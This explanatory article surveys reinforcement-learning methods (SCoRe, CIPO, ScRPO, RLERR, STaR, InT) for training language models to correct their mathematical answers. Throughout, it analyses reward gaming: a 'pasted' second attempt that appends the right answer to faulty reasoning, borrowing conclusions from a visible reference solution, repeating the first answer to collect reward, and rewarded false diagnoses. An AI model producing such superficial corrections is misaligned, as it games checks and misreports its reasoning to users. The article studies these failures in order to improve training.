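# Training language models to repair their own wrong answers with reference solutions, and how correction rewards are gamed

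## What is rewarded when a model corrects itself

Developers can train a language model to correct its own mistakes by asking it for a second answer after its first and rewarding the second if it is right. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program samples outputs from a model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics, the score usually comes from comparing the output with a *reference answer*, which is the correct final result, or a *reference solution*, which is a worked derivation of that result.

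A program that compares final answers rewards the model for ending on the right one, whether or not the model found its mistake. This matters because people will later use the model on problems whose answers they don't have.

### One mistake and three second attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. Replacing n with 2 gives 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. The model reached 192 but then wrote that it leaves remainder 1. The correct remainder is 3, since 7 × 27 = 189.

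The model in training is the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's action as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and its policy as the probability it gives to each possible next token after the text so far. Sampling tokens until the answer ends produces one *rollout*. The rollout that ends in 1 is the *first attempt*. The policy then receives the problem, its first attempt and an instruction to correct any error, and writes a *second attempt*. Here are three second attempts it might write. The repaired one follows the correction in Kumar and colleagues' example.

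| Second attempt | Text | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | The factors reduce to 4, 6 and 8. Multiplying them gives 192, and 192 divided by 7 leaves 1. | 1 | 0 |
| Pasted | The factors reduce to 4, 6 and 8, with product 192. Divided by 7, this leaves 1. The answer is 3. | 3 | 1 |
| Repaired | The factor 8 itself leaves 1, so the product behaves like 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. Since 24 = 21 + 3, the remainder is 3. | 3 | 1 |

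A *verifier* scores each attempt 1 or 0. For mathematics, it is a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. For code, the program runs tests. The reworded attempt scores 0. The pasted attempt scores 1 despite its false statement about 192, because the program compares only the final answer.

Only the repaired attempt is a *genuine correction*, because it removes the error and derives the right answer. The reworded and pasted attempts are *superficial rewrites*, which change the wording or the final line but keep the faulty reasoning.

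Whether the verifier is wrong to accept the pasted attempt depends on what its designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. They report precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based mathematics checkers, but this figure concerns final answers and so does not rule out flawed reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) documents real cases in which models reached the correct number by mathematically wrong reasoning.

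The score can also rise when the original reasoning was already sound. If the first attempt gives its answer in a form the grader cannot read, a second attempt that fixes the format raises the score from 0 to 1. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes an experiment, mostly on small and mid-sized models, that forced a readable final answer from reasoning the models had already produced. This alone closed a median 71% of the gap between the apparent gain from self-correction and the gain from changed content.

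### From the score to the update

Training on a verifier's scores has the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training open language models. A common algorithm for it is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and gives each an *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average:

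Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

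Suppose the three second attempts above form one group. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the reworded attempt gets an advantage of −1.41 and the pasted and repaired attempts get +0.71 each. The faulty statement that 192 leaves 1 appears in both the reworded and pasted attempts. The update lowers its probability through the first and raises it through the second. Because advantages in a group add up to zero, the net effect is to lower it only because the group also contains a repaired attempt. If the group held only reworded and pasted attempts, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the update would mainly teach the model to write 3 after the faulty statement.

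Many versions of this training also include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed earlier model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Shen and colleagues call it the standard bound on *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Some later algorithms drop the penalty so that the policy can explore more freely. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, however, the policy's average scores across other tests typically fell as it moved further from its starting point, which is a reason to keep the penalty.

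The penalty does little to prevent the pasted attempt, however, because that attempt departs from ordinary text in only one place. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model. At those settings, raising the probability of one token from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10 would add about 0.3 points to the penalty.

### When every attempt fails

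GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts in the same group. If eight rollouts on the remainder problem all give the wrong answer 1, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the advantage formula gives 0/0. Implementations either add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, or skip the group. Either way, the policy learns nothing about correctness from that problem. The same is true when every rollout succeeds.

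How often a group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers depends on the problem's difficulty. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of G rollouts is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is 83% at p = 0.2 and 15% at p = 0.02. *DRIFT* (2026) takes p = 0.2 as the lower edge of the range where GRPO reliably has a signal.

On hard problems, every attempt in a group usually fails. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found that more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set within 16 tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation does not establish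 causation, since a weaker model fails on more problems to begin with.

The failed rollouts are worth using because they contain a lot of information. The first attempt at the remainder problem has the right substitution, the right product and one wrong division. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failures on a task where the model could run code. Four rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth ended after a single failed call. The other three kept running code until they reached the turn limit and settled on a program with a flawed design. These failures need different remedies, yet the GRPO gradient for the group is exactly zero. The dataset often contains the step that the policy could not find. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation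 that the prompts on which GRPO gives no gradient come with verified reference solutions.

One right answer is enough to restore the signal. With one success among eight rollouts, the formula gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes a method that inserts up to four correct solutions, obtained with help from the reference, into groups of eight in which every rollout failed. Second attempts can also restore the signal if the policy revises its failed answers and only some revisions succeed, because the rewards then differ. However, this difference does not necessarily teach the model to repair its answers, as the pasted attempt shows.

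### A reference that grades and a reference on show

Some methods use the reference only for grading. The verifier has the reference answer, such as the number 3, and the policy sees the problem and its own first attempt. SCoRe (Kumar et al.) works this way. So does the method in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), in which a model answers, argues against its answer and then rules on the argument. The exact-match check comes only after this exchange.

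To write the pasted attempt under these conditions, the policy could guess the 3. Remainders on division by 7 run from 0 to 6, so a policy that has inferred only that 1 is wrong, and chooses at random among the rest, picks 3 one time in six. It could also memorise the answer, because training often repeats the same problems (roughly 13 times in some of the *Tulu 3* experiments).

Other methods give the reference solution to the model that writes or guides the correction, usually the same model being trained, with the reference added to its prompt. In InT, the model reads a reference solution alongside its failed attempt and proposes a replacement for the first wrong step. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines a technique in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers from the problem alone, and the teacher evaluates that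 answer with the reference solution in its prompt. ("On-policy" means that the current version of the model generates the training text.) Methods also differ in how much of the solution they reveal. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening part of a solution to continue, while Duc and colleagues extract a plan from the solution and use it to decide which of its tokens to weight most in training.

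A teacher model recovers from errors much more often when it can see the reference solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this on 50 flawed attempts per model size, cutting each one off just after an error that two judges had confirmed and letting a teacher model continue. The recovery rate was 22.5 to 26 percentage points higher with the reference solution in the prompt than with the problem alone. Mismatched solutions did worse than no solution, so the benefit came from the content of the correct solution. But the teacher may have recovered without locating the error, by using the reference solution to solve the problem again.

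For the remainder problem, a writer who can see the reference solution can produce the pasted attempt every time without guessing. This is *reference borrowing*, which means taking a conclusion from the reference without deriving or checking it.

### What is missing after training

A user who asks for the remainder has neither the 3 nor the derivation, and no verifier runs on the reply. The model also isn't told whether its first attempt was wrong. If developers select only failed rollouts for correction, every correction request in training follows a real mistake. In use, many requests will follow a right answer, so the model has to work out for itself whether anything needs changing. Describing its behaviour therefore requires two numbers: the *fix rate*, the share of wrong first attempts that it makes right, and the *break rate*, the share of right first attempts that it makes wrong.

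Without reference answers, prompting alone did not make the models of 2023 correct their reasoning reliably. Several papers that year had reported that models improved when simply prompted to review their work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these gains depended on using reference answers to decide when to stop, so that a correct first attempt was never revised. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

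Newer models do better, though unevenly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted review on several recent models. On Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution against the formula, review removed about 66% of the errors on average. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the paper's counts imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and broke about 38% of its right ones. Accuracy barely moved, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because the model had more wrong answers to fix than right ones to break. Later models also spoiled some right choices while correcting wrong ones. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when simulation errors matter in computer systems research, review led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and spoil 10, and GPT-5.6 Terra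 to correct 17 and spoil 15.

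## Rewarding a second attempt that the reference only grades

The simplest way to train self-correction is to reward only the second attempt, using the verifier's score. Kumar and colleagues tried this in 2024. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the gap between them did not grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it unchanged. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real correction. The methods below also hide the reference answer from the model, but they change the rewards or the choice of first attempts so that learning to correct earns more reward.

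### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe in response. It trains the model in two stages. In both, the model gets the same instruction to correct any error, whether its first attempt was right or wrong. The verifier's scores for the two attempts are r₁ and r₂.

Stage I maximises

r₂ − β₂ × KL₁

where KL₁ measures how far the policy's first attempts have moved from those of the base model. The first attempt earns nothing for being right. The coefficient β₂ was 0.1 in the mathematics experiments, ten times the ordinary KL coefficient of 0.01 that applies to both attempts. Both attempts come from the same network, so training that improves the second tends to change the first as well. The strong penalty holds the first attempt near its original quality, mistakes included, while the policy learns to write better second attempts in response to it.

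Stage II starts from the resulting model and rewards both attempts:

- First attempt: r₁
- Second attempt: r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The term α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10, is a bonus for progress. On the remainder problem, where the first attempt wrongly ends in 1, a second attempt that also ends in 1 earns 0, and one that ends in the correct answer, 3, earns 1 + 10 = 11. If the first attempt had been right and the second wrong, the second would earn −10.

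In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also gave the policy first attempts sampled from the base model. They found this especially useful in Stage II, when the policy's own first attempts may have drifted from the base model's, and when training data was limited.

### What the bonus changes

The bonus looks like a special payment for turning wrong answers into right ones. A little algebra shows that it works differently. With α = 10, the second attempt's reward is

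r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 10r₁

r₁ is fixed by the time the model writes its second attempt. After a wrong first attempt, success earns 11 and failure earns 0. After a right one, success earns 1 and failure earns −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, compared with 1 without the bonus. Subtracting a number that the second attempt cannot influence does not change the update on average over many samples. The bonus therefore makes the second attempt count eleven times as much, relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, without favouring repair over keeping a right answer.

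This holds because SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with α = 1, and the policy again stopped correcting itself. With a large α, passing the bonus back would even reward the policy for failing on its first attempt.

The subtracted term does add noise to individual updates. Suppose the policy writes eight pairs of attempts at one problem. In four it keeps a right answer (reward 1), in three it fixes a wrong one (reward 11), and in one it leaves a wrong answer wrong (reward 0). If the algorithm compares each second attempt's reward with the average of the other seven, every kept right answer scores 4.1 below that average. The update then makes those attempts less probable, even though they are correct. This effect cancels out over many groups.

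### How much each part of SCoRe contributed

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems. They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
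| No bonus in Stage II | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections in place of Stage II's reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Training on single attempts produced the best first answers, but the model's accuracy fell when it reviewed them. This is the clearest result in the table, since the change between attempts differs from full SCoRe's by 6.8 points, or 34 of the 500 problems. The evidence for the bonus and Stage I separately is weaker. The full method gained 22 problems between the first and second attempts, compared with 13 without the bonus and 11 without Stage I. Each part therefore accounts for around ten problems, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across training runs.

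Much of SCoRe's improvement over the base model comes from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. The method also worked on code. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on one set of Python exercises and tested on another, HumanEval, scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. Without this training, it scored 53.7% and then 56.7%. When Kumar and colleagues allowed the mathematics model more than two attempts, its accuracy rose slightly further and then levelled off.

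### SCoRe on later models

In November 2026, Abbasloo and Cheng published a re-run of SCoRe on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. They kept the two stages, the instruction to look for an error, α = 10 and the two KL coefficients. They trained Qwen for 250 steps and Gemma for 100, compared with 3,000 in the original mathematics experiment. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's test, the model answers, reads an argument against its answer, and then gives a final answer. The results show whether training with SCoRe helps a model decide when to change its answer under challenge. They neither confirm nor refute the original 4.4-point gain, because the test does not measure SCoRe's own second attempt. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, and Self-Disagreement is their proposed method.

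| Model and test | Untrained | SCoRe | Self-Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first answer | 53.3% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, after its own counter-argument | 50.0% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, same first answer and outside counter-argument for all | 52.3% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, first answer | 27.0% | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after its own counter-argument | 19.9% | 31.5% | 37.8% |
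| Gemma-2 9B, same first answer and outside counter-argument for all | 52.9% | 52.1% | 64.3% |

SCoRe scores higher on both models when they respond to their own counter-arguments, and by a lot on Gemma. Those gains could come from better first answers or from counter-arguments that were easier to handle. In the rows with an outside counter-argument, every model received the untrained model's first answer and the same argument from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so only the final decision could differ. SCoRe's advantage disappeared with Gemini's arguments, and with arguments from Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 1.4 points on Gemma and zero on Qwen.

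A second analysis supports this conclusion. Abbasloo and Cheng split each method's gain on 327 questions into the part that came from facing easier situations, such as starting from a right answer more often, and the part that came from making better decisions in the same situation. Changes in decisions under SCoRe contributed −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma. Qwen abandoned right answers on 12.2% of questions after SCoRe, up from 10.3% before.

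Self-Disagreement did improve these decisions. Its reward covers both the answer given after the counter-argument and the model's verdict on that argument, with 0.5 subtracted for either abandoning a right answer or rejecting a valid correction. It also had the advantage of training on the same kind of exchange as the test. SCoRe never trained on arguments, and its skill seems not to have transferred to them.

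### CIPO: turning old attempts into new prompts

SCoRe trains on pairs of attempts. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, instead add correction as a second stream of prompts alongside ordinary GRPO. Their method, *correction-oriented policy optimisation* (CIPO), repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for each of 128 problems, and the verifier scores them.
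2. The training program selects 128 of those rollouts for replay. It takes a share ρ from the right ones and the rest from the wrong ones, and it prefers problems that the policy solved in three to six of its eight tries.
3. It puts each selected rollout into a new prompt after the original problem. The prompt calls the rollout a candidate solution of unknown correctness, and asks the model to refer to it and provide its own solution.
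4. The policy writes eight answers to each new prompt. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, except that a wrong answer to a prompt with a right candidate earns −1.
5. GRPO calculates advantages separately for the original and correction prompts and updates the policy on both, with equal weight.

To save time, the program actually replays rollouts from the previous step, so that it can sample both streams in parallel.

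Ren and colleagues argue that this gets more information out of failures than GRPO does. Plain GRPO treats all wrong rollouts in a group alike. In CIPO, a candidate with one slip near the end, like the wrong division in the remainder problem, is easier to correct than one with a hopeless plan, so the success rate of a candidate's eight corrections reflects how close it was to a right answer. CIPO's preference for problems of medium difficulty limits this benefit. Problems on which every rollout failed enter the replay only when there are too few medium ones, so CIPO does little for these problems, from which plain GRPO learns nothing.

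The separate groups also avoid the noise described above for SCoRe. All eight answers to a correction prompt respond to the same candidate, so the algorithm never compares keeping a right answer with fixing a wrong one. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that needs less computation in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. It applies to outputs with several parts, such as a solution and a later comment on it. They give each part its own advantage, and for the later part they compare only outputs whose first parts were all right or all wrong. Their main experiments concern a model's statement of confidence in its solution. To check the estimates, they sampled 32 new continuations from each fixed solution on 100 problems. Splitting by result came closest to the advantages calculated from those continuations.

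#### The replay mix

If CIPO replayed only wrong rollouts, the policy could learn that the candidate is always wrong. If it replayed mostly right ones, the policy would get little practice at repair. The program therefore adjusts ρ, the share of right candidates, after every step. It starts at 0.3 and must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The update is

ρ_new = ρ × [1 + 0.8(0.80 − R) + 0.3 max(0, R_prev − R) + 0.05 min(c, 3)]

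Here R is the average reward on prompts with right candidates, R_prev is R one step earlier, and c is the number of steps in a row that R has been below the target of 0.80. On these prompts a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an R of 0.80 means the policy keeps 90% of right answers and breaks 10%.

Suppose ρ is 0.30 and R has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, its second step in a row below target. The bracket is 1 + 0.24 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 1.37, so ρ rises to 0.41. The target for the next replay rises from 38 to 52 right candidates out of 128. When the policy keeps more than 90% of right answers, the first term after the 1 becomes negative and the replay shifts back towards failures.

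### CIPO's results

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Before training it scored 46.82%. The table shows GRPO with different amounts of sampling, and CIPO with one part removed at a time.

| Training | Rollouts per step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 128 problems × 8 | 1,024 | 59.83% |
| GRPO, 256 problems × 8 | 2,048 | 59.66% |
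| GRPO, 128 problems × 16 | 2,048 | 61.10% |
| CIPO | 2,048 | 64.38% |
| CIPO, no preference for medium difficulty | 2,048 | 60.98% |
| CIPO, replaying only rollouts from the initial model | 2,048 or fewer | 60.47% |
| CIPO, equal numbers of right and wrong candidates | 2,048 | 60.19% |
| CIPO, no penalty for spoiling a right answer | 2,048 | 57.41% |

Ren and colleagues base their equal-compute comparison on the GRPO run with 256 problems, which CIPO beats by 4.72 points. The GRPO run with 16 rollouts per problem uses the same total number of rollouts and scores higher, so CIPO's 3.28-point lead over that run is the more cautious figure. Matching rollouts only approximately matches compute, because each correction prompt includes a whole earlier solution. PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, reached 62.88% at its best checkpoint, but its training became unstable before 500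 steps.

The model trained with CIPO also solved more of the hardest problems when it had many tries. Judging by its scores with 32 samples per problem on three competition sets, it solved 87 of 100 problems at least once, compared with 81 for GRPO with 256 problems per step. The gain on code was smaller. Seed-Coder-8B averaged 54.27% on two coding benchmarks after CIPO and 52.84% after the best GRPO run.

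These figures are for fresh problems. To measure correction itself, Ren and colleagues used CriticBench, which asks a model to judge and correct given solutions. On its mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B corrected 67.64% before training, 70.71% after GRPO and 75.38% after CIPO. Its score for judging whether a solution was right hardly differed between the two methods, at 93.87 after GRPO and 94.00 after CIPO. The extra gain therefore seems to come more from producing a right answer after reading a candidate than from recognising that the candidate is wrong. Correction also improved on symbolic and algorithmic problems, which were not in the training data, but not on commonsense questions.

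### Why the penalty result is hard to interpret

Removing CIPO's penalty for spoiling right answers lowered the average from 64.38% to 57.41%, below the 59.83% for plain GRPO. Ren and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents over-correction.

Their equations make it hard to see how it could do so directly. If a candidate was right, the penalty changes the possible rewards in its group from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the difference. With six right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, with or without the penalty.

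The penalty can still affect training through the replay mix, because R includes it. Suppose the policy keeps 85% of right answers. With the penalty, R is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which is below the target, so the program replays more right candidates. Without the penalty, R is 0.85, and the program replays fewer of them. Removing the penalty may therefore have filled the replay with wrong candidates and trained the policy to treat the candidates it reads as wrong. The code may also normalise rewards differently from the equations.

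Chance could also explain the results, which are reported without a spread across training runs. Every version of CIPO with one part missing scored below the GRPO run with 16 rollouts per problem. Either all the parts depend heavily on one another, or some of the differences are noise. Developers who want the penalty to change the advantages directly could skip the division by the standard deviation, as some GRPO variants do. The penalty would then double the advantages in a group with a right candidate.

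### Rewarding the diagnosis

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) updates the model only on its explanation of what went wrong, whereas the methods described so far update it on the whole second attempt. It runs ordinary GRPO with 12 rollouts per problem and saves wrong answers to problems that the policy solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Every five iterations, it gives the policy answers from this pool, with a prompt stating that the solution failed and asking for an "Analysis" followed by a "Corrected Solution". The verifier checks the corrected answer, but the resulting advantage applies only to the words in the analysis.

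The aim is to teach a general habit of finding mistakes without teaching answers to particular problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ScRPO averaged 64.8% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 77.8% and 76.4%. Applying the update to the whole response lowered the score by 1.4 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger, which would put the larger model slightly below GRPO.

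These benchmarks test first answers to new problems, so they don't show whether the model became better at correcting itself. The verifier also doesn't check the analysis, so if the model blames its wrong remainder on a misread question and then happens to divide correctly, the false diagnosis is rewarded. Because the pool contains only wrong answers and the prompt labels them as wrong, the model is not trained to leave a correct answer unchanged.

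Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, do grade the diagnosis. Their method, RLERR, concerns moments within a single long answer when the model stops to check itself. They first fine-tune a model on its critiques of its own solutions, keeping only critiques that reach the reference answer. Then they run GRPO, using a stronger language model, such as GPT-4o, to score the model's reflections from 0 to 10 on how true, constructive, specific, thorough and informative they are. A reflection that finds fault with a correct step, or approves a wrong one, can score at most 2.

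The judge's prompt contains the problem and the model's reasoning but no reference answer, so the judge has to check the mathematics itself. Wang and colleagues combine the judge's score with a reward for the final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with both rewards reached nearly 49% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its accuracy levelled off at 42–44% with either reward alone.

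They also asked a 7-billion-parameter model to correct a different model's solutions to the 30 problems of that competition. Seven of those solutions were right and 23 were wrong. Before training, the model fixed one and broke two. After RLERR, it fixed nine (39% of the wrong solutions) and broke one (14% of the right ones), which left 15 of the 30 correct, or 50%. But the trained model averages 63.1% when it solves these problems from scratch, so it would have scored higher without the solutions it was correcting. The nine fixes may owe more to its ability to solve the problems than to any skill at finding another model's errors.

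### Paying extra for a repair, or for any change

Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, adds a payment that depends on a wrong answer becoming right. The model solves a problem, asks itself what would follow if a particular step were wrong, and writes one to three alternative solutions. Each solution earns

1.0 × correct + 0.7 × repair − 0.2 × drift

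The repair term is 1 only if the original answer was wrong and the alternative is right. The drift term penalises signs that the model has changed the problem or produced unusable text, such as a missing final answer. A successful repair therefore receives a reward of 1.7, and a right answer that stays right receives 1.0.

Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this reward favours repair. A right alternative scores 1.7 more than a wrong one after a wrong original, but only 1.0 more after a right original, with no additional penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Parab subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the update preserves this difference.

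The evidence that this helps is weak. On GSM8K, Parab's tables show gains of 0.2 to 2.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, for four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The abstract gives gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points, which these tables do not support. Two alternatives worked better than three on the one model Parab tested with both.

Pavlenko and colleagues try a different incentive when a model gets two attempts at a mathematics problem. If both answers are wrong but different, the second earns 0.1. This discourages the policy from repeating its first answer and provides a training signal even when no second attempt succeeds. On the remainder problem, changing 1 to 5 would earn 0.1, even though both answers are wrong.

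The effect of such a small reward depends on the algorithm. Suppose eight second attempts are all wrong and two of them give a new answer. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, those two each receive an advantage of +0.075. If it also divides by the standard deviation, they each receive +1.73, the same as if they were the only two right answers in the group. Pavlenko and colleagues leave out the division in their standard settings, which keeps the advantage for merely changing an answer small.

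### What each formula pays

The table shows the reward for a second attempt under each method, before any KL penalty. The update depends mainly on differences in reward between outcomes that follow the same kind of first attempt, so the useful comparisons are between the first two columns of figures and between the last two. Only RLERR's judge reads the reasoning, so every other method gives the same reward to a genuine correction as to a correct answer added after faulty work.

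| Method | Right, stays right | Right, becomes wrong | Wrong, becomes right | Wrong, stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score alone (SCoRe Stage I) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SCoRe Stage II, α = 10 | 1 | −10 | 11 | 0 |
| CIPO | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ScRPO (applies to the analysis only) | Does not occur | Does not occur | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Self-Questioning, before the drift penalty | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
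| Two-attempt reward of Pavlenko and colleagues, extra term only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 if the answer changes |
| RLERR, judge's score out of 10 | 9–10 if the model checks by another method | 0–2 if it rejects a correct step | 6–10 | 0–2 if it approves the error, 3–5 if it tries and fails to fix it |

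## Letting the model read the reference solution while it repairs

On the hardest problems, second attempts fail too, so the methods above have little to reward. A model that can read the reference solution repairs its attempts much more often, but it must also learn to work without one. Some methods have the model write a repair with the solution in its prompt, then train it to write the same text from the problem alone. Others let a copy of the model read the solution, and train the original towards the copy's next-word predictions.

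### Reasoning towards a known answer

The first approach dates to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning. In each cycle, the model answered every question in a dataset step by step, and a program kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. *STaR* then fine-tuned the original model on everything kept. This loop stalls when the remaining questions are all too hard for the model, because a failed question adds no training data.

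Zelikman and colleagues therefore added *rationalisation*. For each failed question, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. In one of their example prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the reasoning reached the marked answer, they deleted the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if the model had produced it without the hint.

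Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K it raised accuracy only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and it added only 0.5% of the training questions.

The filter checks only the final answer, which is easy to get right when the prompt contains it, so the pasted attempt at the remainder problem would pass. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote that the question implied the answer without explaining why. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning on tasks where guessing often succeeds. Rationalisation also makes no use of the failed attempt, so the model gets no credit for the steps it had right.

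### InT: replacing the first wrong step

InT, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps as much of the failed attempt as possible. The name is short for intervention training, and an *intervention* is a single step that replaces the first wrong one. In the main experiments one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, does all the work:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model reads the problem, the reference solution and the failed attempt, which a program has split into numbered steps. It checks each step against the solution.
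3. It picks the first critical error. This must be a false statement or a fallacy that derails the argument, and no later step may take it back.
4. It writes one replacement step from the student's point of view. The step should point towards the solution without giving the answer.
5. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
6. The model continues 32 times from the sound steps and the replacement, without the reference solution. The replacement stays in the training set if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
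7. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the sound steps followed by the replacement.
8. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, for 400 steps.

In the remainder problem, the wrong division might be replaced with "Before stating the remainder, find the largest multiple of 7 below 192." The model would still have to find 189 and subtract it from 192.

Replacements are short, usually under 200 tokens, while whole attempts average nearly 7,000. They can also fix late errors that a hint about how to begin would not address, and more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

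### What the replacement contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 Olympiad-level problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They sampled 32 continuations per problem from several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| Sound steps only | 31 | 0.0726% |
| Sound steps and the original error | 29 | 0.0713% |
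| Sound steps and a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| Sound steps and a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the replacement | 101 | 2.87% |

Replacing the erroneous step made the success rate 22 times as high, and the model solved 80 problems instead of 29. Cutting the attempt off just before the error hardly helped, so the new step has to contain something useful. Most of that useful content came from the reference solution. When the model wrote replacements without seeing the reference solution, it solved only 47 problems.

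This leaves two explanations for the gain. A replacement may correct the model's reasoning, or it may bring in a fact from the solution that the model could not have derived. The continuation test in step 6 cannot tell these apart, because it shows only that the model can finish the problem once it has the new step.

The test is also lenient. With the original error still in place, the model succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 29 problems, so a useless replacement would pass on about 9% of the problems tested. Some of the 80 successes may therefore not be due to the replacement. The filters left 1,076 of more than 4,000 hard problems for training.

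### Keeping the final answer out of the repair

InT has two safeguards against leaked answers. Yang and colleagues prompt the model to check its draft for the exact final answer and revise the draft if necessary. They then discard the few replacements that still contain the answer.

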